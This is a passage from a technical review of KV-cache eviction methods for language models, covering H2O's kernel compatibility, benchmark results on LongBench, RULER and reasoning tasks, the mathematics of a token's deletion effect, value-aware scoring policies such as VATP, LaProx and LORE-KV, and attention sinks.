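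SpAtten's chip ranks tokens with a purpose-built circuit, but H2O has to run on ordinary GPUs, where the fastest attention programs, or kernels, never store the attention weights H2O needs. The best known of these kernels, FlashAttention, divides the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the GPU's fastest memory, adds each block's contribution to the output, and discards the weights. As He and colleagues point out, its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a stored matrix of weights grows with the square of the length.

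For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, the full attention matrix has 1.07 billion entries per head, or 2.1 GB at 2 bytes each. H2O needs only the 32,768 column totals, but FlashAttention can't add them up as it runs. Each weight is a share of its row's total, which is available only after the kernel has processed all the keys in the row. By then it has discarded the earlier blocks. Computing the column totals therefore requires either storing the full matrix or making a second pass over the queries and keys.

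*Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) calls H2O incompatible with FlashAttention for this reason. The problem remains with newer models than those Zhang and colleagues used to test H2O. In *EpiKV* (2026), a comparison of eviction policies, every policy that ranks tokens by attention weights needs either a slower standard kernel or a custom one.

The difficulty is greatest in prefill, because a decoding step adds only one row of weights per head. *MemDecay* (2026) still describes reading the weights at every decoding step as impractical with the kernels that commercial systems use.

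Zhang and colleagues include the time to build the reduced cache in their speed tests. On the larger of their two GPUs, with equal batch sizes, H2O was 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as the system they built it on. The smallest gain came with the longest prompt, 7,000 tokens. A slower prefill could explain this, but that test also used a larger model and only one request at a time, so prompt length may not be the reason.

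Later methods avoid most of this work by computing attention weights for only a few queries. Yefei He and colleagues call these queries probe tokens and use FlashAttention for the rest. If the number of probes is a fixed share of the prompt, such as 10%, the work still grows with the square of the prompt's length. *ZipVL* (2024), which applies the idea to models that process images and text, uses 128 probes for prompts of any length, 64 of them recent tokens and 64 random. For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, this means computing 4.2 million weights per head, 1/256 of the full matrix.

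AhaKV sums attention over only the last few queries, which reduces the bias and requires only a few rows of the attention matrix. It also changes the ranking. A token that hundreds of early queries attended to is a heavy hitter under H2O, but AhaKV may evict it if the latest queries give it little attention.

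## How well does a model perform on heavy hitters and recent tokens alone?

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that on most of the tasks they tried, models did about as well using H2O with a fifth of the usual cache as they did with the full cache. Researchers have since reported much larger drops in performance when testing H2O on longer texts and with smaller cache budgets. Part of the difference comes from the smaller budgets, and part comes from the original tasks, several of which a model can do with very little of its context.

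### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT and LLaMA, both from Meta, and GPT-NeoX-20B, three families of open models with 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. In six of the eight tasks, the model chose between fixed answers. In PiQA, for example, it picked the better of two ways to do an everyday job, and in Winogrande it decided which of two nouns fitted a gap in a sentence. The prompts for these tasks normally contained five solved examples before the question. In the other two tasks, the model summarised a news article without any examples.

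At a 20% budget, H2O scored close to the full cache on most tasks, while a cache of only the most recent tokens did far worse. In two summarisation tests with LLaMA models, recent tokens alone failed even at a 60% budget, while H2O matched the full cache at 20%. News articles usually put the main facts first, so H2O's bias towards early tokens may have helped it here.

Zhang and colleagues also report that H2O generated up to 29 times as many tokens per second as two widely used systems, DeepSpeed ZeRO-Inference and Hugging Face Accelerate, and up to 3 times as many as a third, FlexGen. They built H2O on top of FlexGen, so the factor of 29 includes FlexGen's advantage over the other two systems. When OPT-30B summarised news articles on a GPU with 16 GB of memory, Accelerate generated 0.23 tokens per second, FlexGen 3.29 and H2O 6.70. FlexGen was about 14 times as fast as Accelerate, and H2O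 was about twice as fast as FlexGen.

H2O gains speed both by reading less data at each step and by making room for more requests at once. On an 80 GB GPU, with both systems handling 24 requests at a time, OPT-6.7B generated 494 tokens per second under FlexGen and 919 under H2O. Increasing the number of requests to 64 raised H2O's speed to 1,161 tokens per second, while FlexGen ran out of memory. Some of the speed tests used sequences of up to 10,000 tokens, but OPT was trained on sequences of only up to 2,048, so those tests don't show how good the generated text is.

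### Heavy hitters without recent tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested each half of the cache separately to find out what it contributes. The table shows OPT-30B's percentage of correct answers next to the score expected from guessing.

| Task | Guessing | Full cache | Recent tokens only | Heavy hitters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | 50 | 78.51 | 55.82 | 67.25 | 78.45 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 43.20 | 25.20 | 26.60 | 43.00 |
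| MathQA | 20 | 26.23 | 20.87 | 21.98 | 26.87 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 70.24 | 49.17 | 47.36 | 69.06 |

Heavy hitters and recent tokens together nearly match the full cache, but neither is enough alone. Zhang and colleagues write that heavy hitters alone consistently did better than recent tokens alone, and infer that heavy hitters may contribute more. On Winogrande, however, the model scored 47.36 with heavy hitters alone and 49.17 with recent tokens alone. Both scores are below the 50 expected from guessing, so the difference between them means little.

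Most of the evidence that heavy hitters alone can preserve accuracy comes from PiQA. With the full cache, OPT-30B scores 28.5 points above chance on that test, and it kept 17 of those points with heavy hitters alone. The smaller OPT-13B kept 26 of its 27. On OpenBookQA and MathQA, OPT-30B scored within two points of chance with heavy hitters alone. MathQA could show only a small loss, because the model scores just six points above chance even with the full cache.

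### What the original tasks could detect

An eviction policy can only lower a score if the task depends on the evicted text. Zhang and colleagues also ran the full cache with shorter prompts, which lets us check whether it does. In COPA, shown in the table below, the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event.

| | PiQA | COPA | OpenBookQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache, five examples | 80.09 | 81.00 | 44.80 | 71.51 |
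| Full cache, one example | 79.11 | 76.00 | 43.60 | 70.24 |
| Full cache, no examples | 78.89 | 76.00 | 41.40 | 70.00 |
| H2O at 20%, five examples | 79.22 | 85.00 | 43.80 | 71.67 |
| Recent tokens at 20%, five examples | 57.94 | 56.00 | 28.40 | 51.30 |

Deleting all five examples, which make up about five sixths of the prompt, lowers the score by only 1.2 points on PiQA and by at most 5 points on any of the four tasks. A policy could therefore discard every example and still appear almost lossless, as long as the question remained available to the model.

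Zhang and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence for H2O. A 20% budget holds about as many tokens as 1.2 examples, yet H2O scored higher on all four tasks than a full cache with one example and the question. But its lead was only two of 1,838 questions on PiQA and one of 500 on OpenBookQA. COPA has only 100 questions, so H2O's four-point lead there over the five-example prompt amounts to four answers.

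The same comparison suggests that missing information does not explain why recent tokens alone did so badly. A window of 1.2 examples usually contains the whole question, yet the model scored 57.94 on PiQA with that window and 78.89 with the question alone in a new prompt. One difference is that the window had dropped the prompt's first tokens, which often serve as attention sinks. Losing them may disrupt the model even if it has all the text it needs.

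H2O would normally keep these first tokens, so some of its advantage over recent tokens may come from them rather than from important content later in the text. Comparing H2O with StreamingLLM, a policy that keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, would separate these two effects. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for summarisation, and H2O did markedly better, but the recent-only results in the tables above have no such control. Their test of masking the heavy hitters, which drastically reduced accuracy, has the same problem because it also removed the first tokens if they were among the heavy hitters.

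The solved examples also make a 20% budget seem smaller than it was. With one example or none, prompts were 100 to 300 tokens long, and on some tasks H2O needed 30–40% of the cache. Suppose an example and a question each take 200 tokens. With no examples, a 40% budget is 80 tokens. With five examples, the prompt has 1,200 tokens, so a 20% budget is 240 tokens, three times as many for the same question.

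It is also unclear whether the choice of heavy hitters mattered much on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that adding 4-bit quantisation to H2O did no harm. OPT-30B scored 78.80 on PiQA with quantisation and 78.45 without it. But *Q-Hitter* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the H2O paper, reports that quantising keys and values to 4 bits changes more than half of the tokens H2O would select, especially in deeper layers. Its plots are for models with only 70 million and 410 million parameters, so the change may be smaller in OPT-30B. If it is similar, OPT-30B performed equally well with a considerably different set of heavy hitters.

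A model can get nearly the same score with H2O as with the full cache and still produce different output. On PiQA, the full cache scored 78.51 and H2O scored 78.45, a difference of one correct answer, but H2O could have made 100 right answers wrong and 99 wrong answers right. In a free-text example, LLaMA-7B continued a story about a musician in a café. It wrote "He began to play, and the" with both caches, then described the customers with the full cache and the sound filling the room with H2O.

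### Long documents

LongBench tests models on longer texts with tasks such as question answering, summarisation and code completion. Its 16 English tasks have average inputs of about 1,200 to 18,400 words. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare policies on Mistral-7B. The full cache averaged 42.51. With 128 tokens per head, H2O averaged 34.40 and StreamingLLM 27.63. With 512 tokens per head, H2O rose to 37.22 and StreamingLLM to 29.60, but SnapKV reached 40.26. SnapKV ranks prompt tokens by the attention they receive from the last few queries of the prompt.

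These budgets are much tighter than the original 20%: for a text of 9,000 words, 128 tokens is about 1% of the cache. The losses therefore do not contradict the 2023 results. But the small cache explains only part of the losses. Bilal and colleagues propose LORE-KV, a policy that drafts several short continuations and keeps the prompt tokens that matter most to those drafts. With 128 tokens it averaged 40.28, a loss of 2.2 points compared with 8.1 for H2O, so nearly three quarters of H2O's loss in this test came from its choice of tokens.

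The averages conceal large differences between tasks, as six of the sixteen show.

| Task | Full cache | H2O, 128 tokens | StreamingLLM, 128 tokens | H2O, 512 tokens | StreamingLLM, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions from labelled examples) | 71.00 | 39.00 | 43.50 | 42.00 | 62.00 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 86.23 | 82.52 | 74.22 | 85.22 | 72.36 |
| Passage retrieval | 86.98 | 79.56 | 31.65 | 86.45 | 18.17 |
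| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 42.77 | 30.63 | 28.05 | 32.33 | 30.21 |
| GovReport (summarising reports) | 32.87 | 20.65 | 18.44 | 23.65 | 24.44 |
| Passage counting | 2.75 | 2.98 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 2.48 |

With 128 cached tokens, H2O keeps 96% of the full cache's score on TriviaQA but only 55% on TREC. Mistral may be able to answer many TriviaQA questions from its training, without the documents. In TREC, the examples in the prompt define the labels. StreamingLLM does better there, perhaps because its long unbroken window preserves whole examples, while H2O uses half its slots for scattered tokens. H2O does better on passage retrieval, where the model has to identify which passage a summary describes. StreamingLLM has usually dropped the right passage, but H2O scores almost as well as the full cache with 512 tokens.

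Some tasks also have full-cache scores too low to fall far. The model can hardly count passages even with the full cache, so no policy can lower that score much. For summaries, LongBench measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary, and the full cache scores only 32.87 on GovReport. H2O's 12-point drop there is more than a third of the score, but it lowers the average over sixteen tasks far less than the 32-point drop on TREC does.

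### Finding planted facts

Eviction reduces performance far more on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks, most of which require the model to find items hidden in a long text. In a typical task, a sentence containing a number is placed among unrelated essays, and the model has to report the number. The model can't infer the number from its training or from the rest of the text.

*Judge Q* (2025), which proposes a policy that uses specially trained queries, also tests H2O on inputs of 8,192 tokens. The full cache scored 87.18. H2O scored 41.61 with 512 cached tokens, or about 6% of the text, and 28.71 with 256. StreamingLLM scored 16.95 and 14.45 at those sizes, and SnapKV scored 62.76 and 57.83. With 512 tokens, H2O kept less than half of the full cache's score, compared with 88% on LongBench. It still did much better than StreamingLLM, so its heavy hitters must include some useful tokens beyond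 those at the start.

Whether a policy appears to work can depend on the benchmark. Kim and Park used SnapKV to evict half of Qwen3-8B's cache. On LongBench, the score fell from 47.27 to 45.12, a drop many users might accept. On RULER with texts of 4,000 tokens, it fell from 95.37 to 55.23.

RULER scores also vary widely between papers. SnapKV did worse in Kim and Park's test when keeping half of a short text than in *Judge Q* when keeping 6% of a longer one, possibly because of where the question was placed. SnapKV ranks tokens using the question's own queries if the question is at the end of the prompt, but it can't do so if the question arrives after eviction. Policies are therefore best compared within one paper, where they share a model and a procedure.

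The choice of policy matters on RULER even at a 20% budget, the share at which H2O had looked nearly lossless. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 66.57 at this budget with CriticalKV, the strongest earlier policy it compared. The model averaged 84.91 with DefensiveKV, which the paper proposes, and 86.39 with a version that also adjusts the budget by layer.

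### Long chains of reasoning

In all these tests, most of the cache holds the prompt. But a reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers, so its cache fills mainly with its own text. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) tested eviction on four reasoning models and one non-reasoning model, Llama-3.1-8B. The tests used caches of 128 to 512 tokens, two random samples of 100 questions from each dataset, and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer.

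H2O did well compared with most other policies. On the reasoning models it generally came second to SnapKV-D, a version of SnapKV that Liu and colleagues extended to decoding. SnapKV-D re-ranks the cache every 128 tokens by attention from the latest queries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Nemotron-Nano-8B, one of the reasoning models.

| Questions | Full cache | H2O, 128 tokens | SnapKV-D, 128 tokens | H2O, 512 tokens | StreamingLLM, 512 tokens |
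|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64 | 22 | 65 | 57 | 53 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45 | 16 | 41 | 33 | 34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 51 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions about facts) | 89 | 76 | 83 | 83 | 69 |

With a budget of 128 tokens, H2O loses about two thirds of its mathematics score but only four points on CommonsenseQA. A calculation depends on intermediate results that exist only in the cache, while a model can often answer a common-sense question without its earlier reasoning steps. With 512 tokens, H2O recovers most of its loss on GSM8K. But StreamingLLM does almost as well on both mathematics sets, so at that budget, selecting tokens by accumulated attention score adds little over keeping just the first and most recent ones. In samples of this size, gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

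H2O came closer to the full cache on Llama-3.1-8B, which writes shorter answers. With 512 tokens, it scored 83% on GSM8K, compared with 88% for the full cache, and 89% on StrategyQA, compared with 83%. Liu and colleagues found no single best policy for this model. They conclude that H2O falls significantly short of the full cache on nearly every dataset when used with the reasoning models.

The 2,048-token limit on answer length complicates the comparison. On MATH-500, Nemotron wrote 1,616 tokens on average with the full cache and 1,753 with H2O. Both averages are close enough to the limit that it probably cut off many answers, and a policy that makes the model write more will leave more unfinished. But this can't be the main reason H2O trails SnapKV-D. On two of the three models for which Liu and colleagues report lengths, answers were longer with SnapKV-D, and it still scored much higher.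 The timing of eviction is a more likely contributor. If SnapKV-D removes tokens only once every 128 steps, its cache presumably grows past the budget in between, which would be a considerable advantage when the budget is 128.

H2O also slowed generation in these tests. On GSM8K, the model generated 30.7 tokens per second with the full cache and between 23.4 and 25.8 with H2O, depending on the budget. Answers of this length need only a small cache, so shrinking it saved little reading time, and updating the scores probably took longer than the time saved. Zhang and colleagues measured speed gains with much larger caches, often with many requests at once.

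Liu and colleagues also measured how much each policy changed the model's attention weights on GSM8K. SnapKV-D changed them least, followed by H2O, StreamingLLM and KNorm, a policy that keeps the tokens with the shortest key vectors. Average accuracy was highest for SnapKV-D and fell in the same order. This is consistent with the idea that a policy works by preserving attention, but the comparison covers only four policies, which also differ in how often they evict tokens and how many recent tokens they keep.

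## How much does removing one token change an attention head's output?

A head affects the rest of the model only through its output, so evicting a token does harm only if that output changes. The size of the change depends on the token's attention weight and on the value vectors of that token and the others. H2O scores tokens using only the attention weights. Several later policies also use the value vectors, and most of their papers report better results, though the improvement often has other possible causes.

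### The deletion effect

Suppose a token has attention weight *a* and value *v*, and the head loses its key and value. The exponentials of the other tokens stay the same but now add up to a smaller total, so the softmax multiplies each remaining weight by 1/(1 − *a*). The remaining tokens contributed *o* − *av* to the old output *o*. Rescaling gives the new output, (*o* − *av*)/(1 − *a*), and subtracting this from the old one gives the deletion effect:

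*o* − (*o* − *av*)/(1 − *a*) = *a*/(1 − *a*) · (*v* − *o*)

The first factor grows with the token's weight, from 0.01 at a weight of 0.01 to 1 at a weight of 0.5 and 9 at a weight of 0.9. The second factor is the difference between the token's value and the head's average output with the token included. If the two are equal, removing the token changes nothing, however large its weight, because the remaining tokens have the same average.

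Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are single numbers: 2, 1 and 8. The head's output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.3.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Weight times value | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Output without the token | 2.75 | 2.86 | 1.67 |
| Size of the deletion effect | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

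Ranking the tokens by how much their deletion changes the output reverses their ranking by attention. A policy that drops the token with the least attention drops token 3, which changes the output most. Dropping token 1 changes the output least, even though it has six times the weight of token 3, because its value is close to the output.

Multiplying the weight by the size of the value doesn't correct this. The product is 1.2 for token 1 and 0.8 for token 3, so token 1 still ranks higher, and the head would drop token 2. The product uses a value's distance from zero instead of its distance from the output, which is what the deletion effect depends on. Adding 10 to all three values raises the output to 12.3 and leaves the deletion effects unchanged, but the products become 7.2, 3.3 and 1.8, which puts the tokens in the same order as their attention weights.

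### Weight times value length

The product is still the simplest way to bring values into the score. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* proposes it as Value-Aware Token Pruning (VATP), which multiplies H2O's accumulated attention score by the length of the token's value vector, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. These lengths vary considerably between tokens in every layer and head of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the model the paper examines.

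VATP beat H2O on 12 of LongBench's 16 English tasks when both kept half the cache. The average for LLaMA-2-7B-chat was 31.8 with H2O, 32.2 with VATP and 32.7 with the full cache. For Vicuna-7B, the averages were 30.5, 31.5 and 31.8. VATP recovered about half of H2O's loss on LLaMA-2 and about three quarters on Vicuna, but those losses were small. Nearly half of the gain on Vicuna came from one task, TriviaQA, where the score rose from 79.06 to 86.57. On a question-answering dataset that the paper tested at several cache sizes, VATP improved on H2O mainly at the larger sizes, where H2O loses the least.

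VATP also needs an exception for attention sinks. Their value vectors are close to zero in most heads, so the product ranks them near the bottom. VATP therefore keeps the first few tokens regardless of their score. The deletion effect ranks such tokens high without an exception. For example, removing a token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of zero multiplies the head's output by 2.5.

In *LongFlow*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) derive the product *av* from the deletion effect by assuming that the softmax total stays the same when a token is removed. The other weights then don't grow, so the output only loses *av*. They prove that the resulting error is at most 2*Va*/(1 − *a*), where *V* is the length of the longest value vector, and conclude that the approximation is very accurate for tokens with small weights.

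For a small weight, the deletion effect is about *a*(*v* − *o*), so replacing it with *av* causes an error of about *ao*. This error is small in absolute terms, but relative to *av* it is the length of *o* divided by the length of *v*, however small the weight. For example, suppose a head's output is 2, and two of its tokens each have a weight of 0.01, with values of 2 and −1. The products are 0.02 and 0.01 in size, but the deletion effects are about 0 and 0.03. The product is a good substitute only if the output is short compared with the value vectors, as it is when the values point in different directions and mostly cancel out.

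However, the product *av* needs little extra computation, because a head already computes it for every token. LongFlow can therefore score tokens inside the attention kernel, using only the current query and no stored totals. Su and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with 128 sequences of 3,200 tokens, and attention took 8 milliseconds with their kernel and 47 with H2O.

### From the head to the layer

A layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix called the output projection, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. If the matrix multiplies the first entry of a vector by 3 and the second by 0.1, a change of (1, 0) in the head's output has thirty times the effect of a change of (0, 1), although both changes have the same length.

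Only some eviction policies account for this. In *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, Mai and Kim (2026) note that CAOTE and LAVa use value vectors but leave out the projection, whereas CriticalKV uses information about the output to rescale average attention weights. Bilal and colleagues describe OBCache, which measures how much eviction changes the attention output, and AnDPro, which uses the projected output.

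Mai and Kim's own policy, LaProx, starts from the output of the whole layer. For each head and token, it takes the attention weights that the token receives from the last few queries of the prompt, computes the square root of the sum of their squares, and multiplies this by the length of the token's projected value vector. The result is the overall size of the token's contribution through that head to the layer's output across those queries. Like VATP's product, it ignores the rescaling of the other weights.

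Squaring the weights favours a token that one query attends to strongly over one that many queries attend to weakly. Before multiplying by the values, the comma with 10,000 tiny weights would score 0.1 and the phone-number digit with one large weight would score 0.8, which reverses H2O's ranking. But squaring helps the digit only if the query that attends to it is among the last few in the prompt.

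Mai and Kim take the formula from the theory of approximating a matrix product by randomly sampling its terms. The expected error is smallest when the chance of picking each term is proportional to its size. LaProx always keeps the largest terms instead of sampling, so the theory motivates the score but doesn't guarantee that it selects the best set.

LaProx also divides the cache differently among heads and layers. Projected scores from different heads are on the same scale because the layer adds up the heads' contributions. Suppose one head's tenth-best token adds 0.001 to the layer's output, and another head's two-hundredth-best adds 0.05. With a fixed 128 slots per head, the layer would keep the first token and evict the second. LaProx puts the tokens of all heads in a single list, so it would rank the second higher. Projected values tend to be larger in deeper layers, so LaProx divides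 each score by its layer's total before comparing layers. It then keeps the highest-scoring entries in the whole model.

With an average of 128 tokens kept per head, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.19 on LongBench under LaProx and 42.31 under SnapKV. It scored 49.51 with the full cache, so LaProx recovered 40% of the points lost under SnapKV. The largest gain was on TREC, where the score rose from 47 to 59. LaProx's advantage seems to shrink as the budget grows. At 1,024 tokens, Bilal and colleagues list 48.94 for LaProx and 48.30 for SnapKV.

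This comparison changes both the score and the way the budget is divided. AdaKV, which also lets the budget vary between heads but ranks tokens by attention, reached 43.12 in the same test, and CriticalKV reached 42.88. Both scored less than a point above SnapKV, while LaProx scored 2.9 points above it. Mai and Kim report that pooling tokens in one list can reduce performance if their scores are not comparable, so the two changes may work best together. But these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from measuring the output instead of attention.

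### Changing only the score

LORE-KV uses the most complete of these scores. It computes the exact effect of deleting a token, applies the output projection and squares the length of the result. It then averages this score over the last 32 queries of the prompt and the queries from its drafted continuations. Bilal and colleagues also tested simpler scores with the same continuations, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of the queries. The table gives average LongBench results for Mistral-7B, which scored 42.51 with its full cache.

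| Score | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion effect with output projection | 40.28 | 41.38 | 41.86 | 42.20 |
| Deletion effect without projection | 40.22 | 41.22 | 41.65 | 42.13 |
| AnDPro's score | 40.24 | 41.30 | 41.74 | 42.15 |
| Attention only | 40.19 | 41.27 | 41.65 | 42.13 |
| Deletion effect with projection, prompt queries only | 35.87 | 37.50 | 38.70 | 39.50 |

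With 128 tokens, the projected deletion effect scores 0.09 points higher than attention. This gap is far smaller than the 95% confidence interval for the average, which ran from 39.97 to 40.59 when Bilal and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three random seeds. The full score ranks first at every budget, so it may have a real advantage over attention, but never by more than about 0.2 points. Without the projection, the deletion effect does no better than attention at two budgets and slightly worse at a third. Bilal and colleagues conclude that deletion scoring is only a minor refinement.

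The choice of queries matters much more. At 128 tokens, removing the drafted continuations lowers the average by 4.4 points, even though the score still uses the exact deletion effect. The use of value vectors therefore explains little of LORE-KV's large lead over H2O. With attention alone and the same drafts, LORE-KV would still have beaten H2O's 34.40 by almost six points.

However, the last row of the table may overstate the role of the queries. At 512 tokens, selecting by deletion effect with prompt queries scored 38.70, while SnapKV, which uses attention from the end of the prompt, scored 40.26. If the two tests differed only in how they ranked tokens, ranking by deletion effect made the selection worse. More probably, some other implementation detail lowered the result. Either way, the comparison provides no evidence that a better ranking method can compensate for poorly chosen queries.

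*KVCompose* (Akulov, Sana and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for scores that include value vectors. The lengths of the value vectors differed by a factor of up to about 100, which suggests that a score based on attention alone could be badly wrong. Akulov and colleagues then multiplied the attention weights by the length of the value vector, either before or after the output projection, and tested these combined scores on a tenth of the questions in a version of RULER with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. RULER scores rose modestly for Qwen models in some settings and fell clearly for Llama-3.1-8B. Akulov and colleagues kept attention as their only criterion, which they call simple and reliable.

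Attention sinks may be one reason for the fall. Multiplying by value length lowers their rank, and KVCompose's selection rule, unlike VATP's, makes no exception for the first tokens. Sinks can't be the whole explanation if the Qwen models had similar sinks and still improved. The experiment tests attention weight times value length, which can differ considerably from the deletion effect, so it is evidence against only that correction. LORE-KV's ablation tests the deletion effect itself.

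*SELKV* (Bouyahiaoui, Boutorh and colleagues, 2026) also found no gain from scoring tokens by weight times value length. Its method normally merges evicted tokens into the ones it keeps, but the paper also tests eviction alone. In that test, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.69 on LongBench with a quarter of the cache, compared with 39.79 for SnapKV and 40.54 for the full cache. The method also combines the choices of different heads in its own way, so this isn't a controlled test of the score either.

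Using value length helped VATP and AhaKV on older Llama models but lowered KVCompose's accuracy on a newer one.

### Why a correct objection may matter so little

Ranking tokens by attention weight can give the opposite order from ranking them by the effect of deleting them, as the three-token example shows. In practice, the difference seems to have little effect on which tokens a policy keeps. Bilal and colleagues compared the ranking by attention from the end of the prompt with LORE-KV's ranking, which uses a different score and different queries. On LongBench, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, and at a budget of 128 the two methods kept 82% of the same tokens.

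One likely reason is that attention weights differ by larger factors than the lengths of value vectors do. When tokens are ranked by weight times value length, their order depends on these ratios. Multiplying every value vector by 1,000 would widen the range of values but leave the order unchanged. Mai and Kim argue that attention cannot represent a token's contribution partly because weights lie in a narrow range between 0 and 1, while projected values cover a much wider one. But weights of 0.5 and 0.0005 both lie between 0 and 1, and one is a thousand times the other. Zhang and colleagues' sparsity figures for OPT show that gaps of a hundredfold or more are common. In Akulov and colleagues' measurements, value lengths differ by a factor of 100 only at the extremes, and most pairs of tokens are presumably much closer. The values therefore mainly affect the order of tokens with similar attention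 scores, and swapping two such tokens near the cut-off may change the output little.

Another reason is that eviction removes many tokens at once, while the deletion effect describes the loss of one. The formula can be extended to a group. If the removed tokens have a total weight of *A*, and their values have a weighted average of *u*, the output changes by

*A*/(1 − *A*) · (*u* − *o*).

Keeping the most-attended tokens makes *A* as small as possible for that query. If the evicted tokens together hold 5% of the attention, the output moves by about 5% of the distance between *u* and *o*, whatever the individual values are. Ranking by attention therefore limits the total change in the output without using the values.

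Ranking tokens by their individual deletion effects offers no such protection. Suppose the head in the example can keep only one of its three tokens. Keeping token 1 gives an output of 2, which is 0.3 away from the original 2.3. Keeping token 2 gives 1, and keeping token 3 gives 8. Token 1 is therefore the best choice, and it has the largest weight but the smallest deletion effect. A policy that ranks by deletion effect would keep token 3, and the output would be 5.7 away from the original.

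Recalculating after each removal reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The head first drops token 1, which raises the output to 2.75. Dropping token 2 next would raise it to 8, so the head drops token 3 instead and ends with an output of 1. That is still further from 2.3 than the result of keeping the most-attended token. The formula is exact for a single deletion, but a policy that keeps 128 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt removes almost 99% of them.

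The third reason is that the weights in the formula are specific to one query. Eviction affects queries the model has not yet computed, and an exact deletion effect for a past query only estimates the effect for a future one. In LORE-KV's ablation, attention weights from drafted continuations gave much better results than exact deletion effects from the prompt.

These explanations suggest that value vectors should matter most when a policy has suitable queries, removes few tokens and must choose between tokens with similar weights. None of the experiments tests that prediction directly. VATP's better results with larger caches are consistent with it, but they come from one dataset.

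### The effect on the final text

All of these scores measure changes inside one head or layer. Su and colleagues say the ideal policy would evict the token whose removal changes the model's final outputs least over all future steps, but they consider this impossible to compute in practice. Their score instead uses the effect on one head's next output, which they estimate from the current query.

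Even accurate scores for each head can give a wrong estimate of how evicting a token affects the layer. Suppose eviction changes one head's projected output by +0.5 and another's by −0.5 along the same direction. The changes cancel when the outputs are summed, so the layer's output stays the same. LORE-KV squares each change, so it would score the token 0.25 in each head, which makes the token appear important. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model interactions between heads or layers. LaProx ranks tokens from different heads together, but it calculates each score from one head, so it can't account for this cancellation either.

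Mai and Kim argue that a large effect on a layer's output persists through the remaining layers because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The addition does pass the change on, but every later layer computes its queries, keys and values from the altered vector and may amplify or counteract the change. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer's layer-by-layer evictions suggest that layers differ in this respect.

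The effect on the final text also depends on how close the most likely next tokens are in probability. If the top two have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a very small change in a head's output can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer, whereas a token with a probability of 0.99 may remain the most likely even after a large change.

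## Why do the first tokens draw so much attention?

In many language models, the first few tokens of a text receive a large share of the attention, whatever those tokens are. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced StreamingLLM. They found that sinks carry little meaning, but that evicting them from the cache can ruin a model's predictions.

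Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-13B predict a book of 65,000 tokens with room for 1,024 tokens in its cache. They measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. It was 5.60 when line breaks replaced the first four tokens.

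Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so comparing logarithms is fairer. Dropping the first four tokens raised the error per token by 6.86, while replacing them with line breaks raised it by 0.04. The model needed some tokens in those positions, but which tokens they were hardly mattered.

Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of initial tokens they kept, with a total cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models. The table gives the perplexities.

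| Model | No initial tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Three of the models need only one of the first tokens, while Llama-2-7B needs about four. The damage from losing all the first tokens also varies, from a collapse in Llama-2-7B to a moderate loss in Falcon-7B.

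The collapse affects answers as well as perplexity. When Llama-2-7B-Chat answered a continuous stream of school science questions, it got 3.58% right with only recent tokens in the cache and 71.34% right when the cache also held the sinks. It got 71.25% right when it saw each question separately.

### A place for unneeded attention

Xiao and colleagues trace attention sinks to the softmax, which makes the weights in each head sum to 1. This holds even when the text has no good match for a head, as may happen when the head attends to earlier occurrences of a name and the name is new. If most of the weight then goes to a token with a value vector close to zero, the head's output changes little. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

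Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a sink whose value is 0, and the remaining 0.2 to other tokens whose values average 1. The output is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the head loses the sink's key and value, the softmax multiplies the other weights by five and the output rises to 1.0, so the head passes on at full strength information that it had mostly suppressed.

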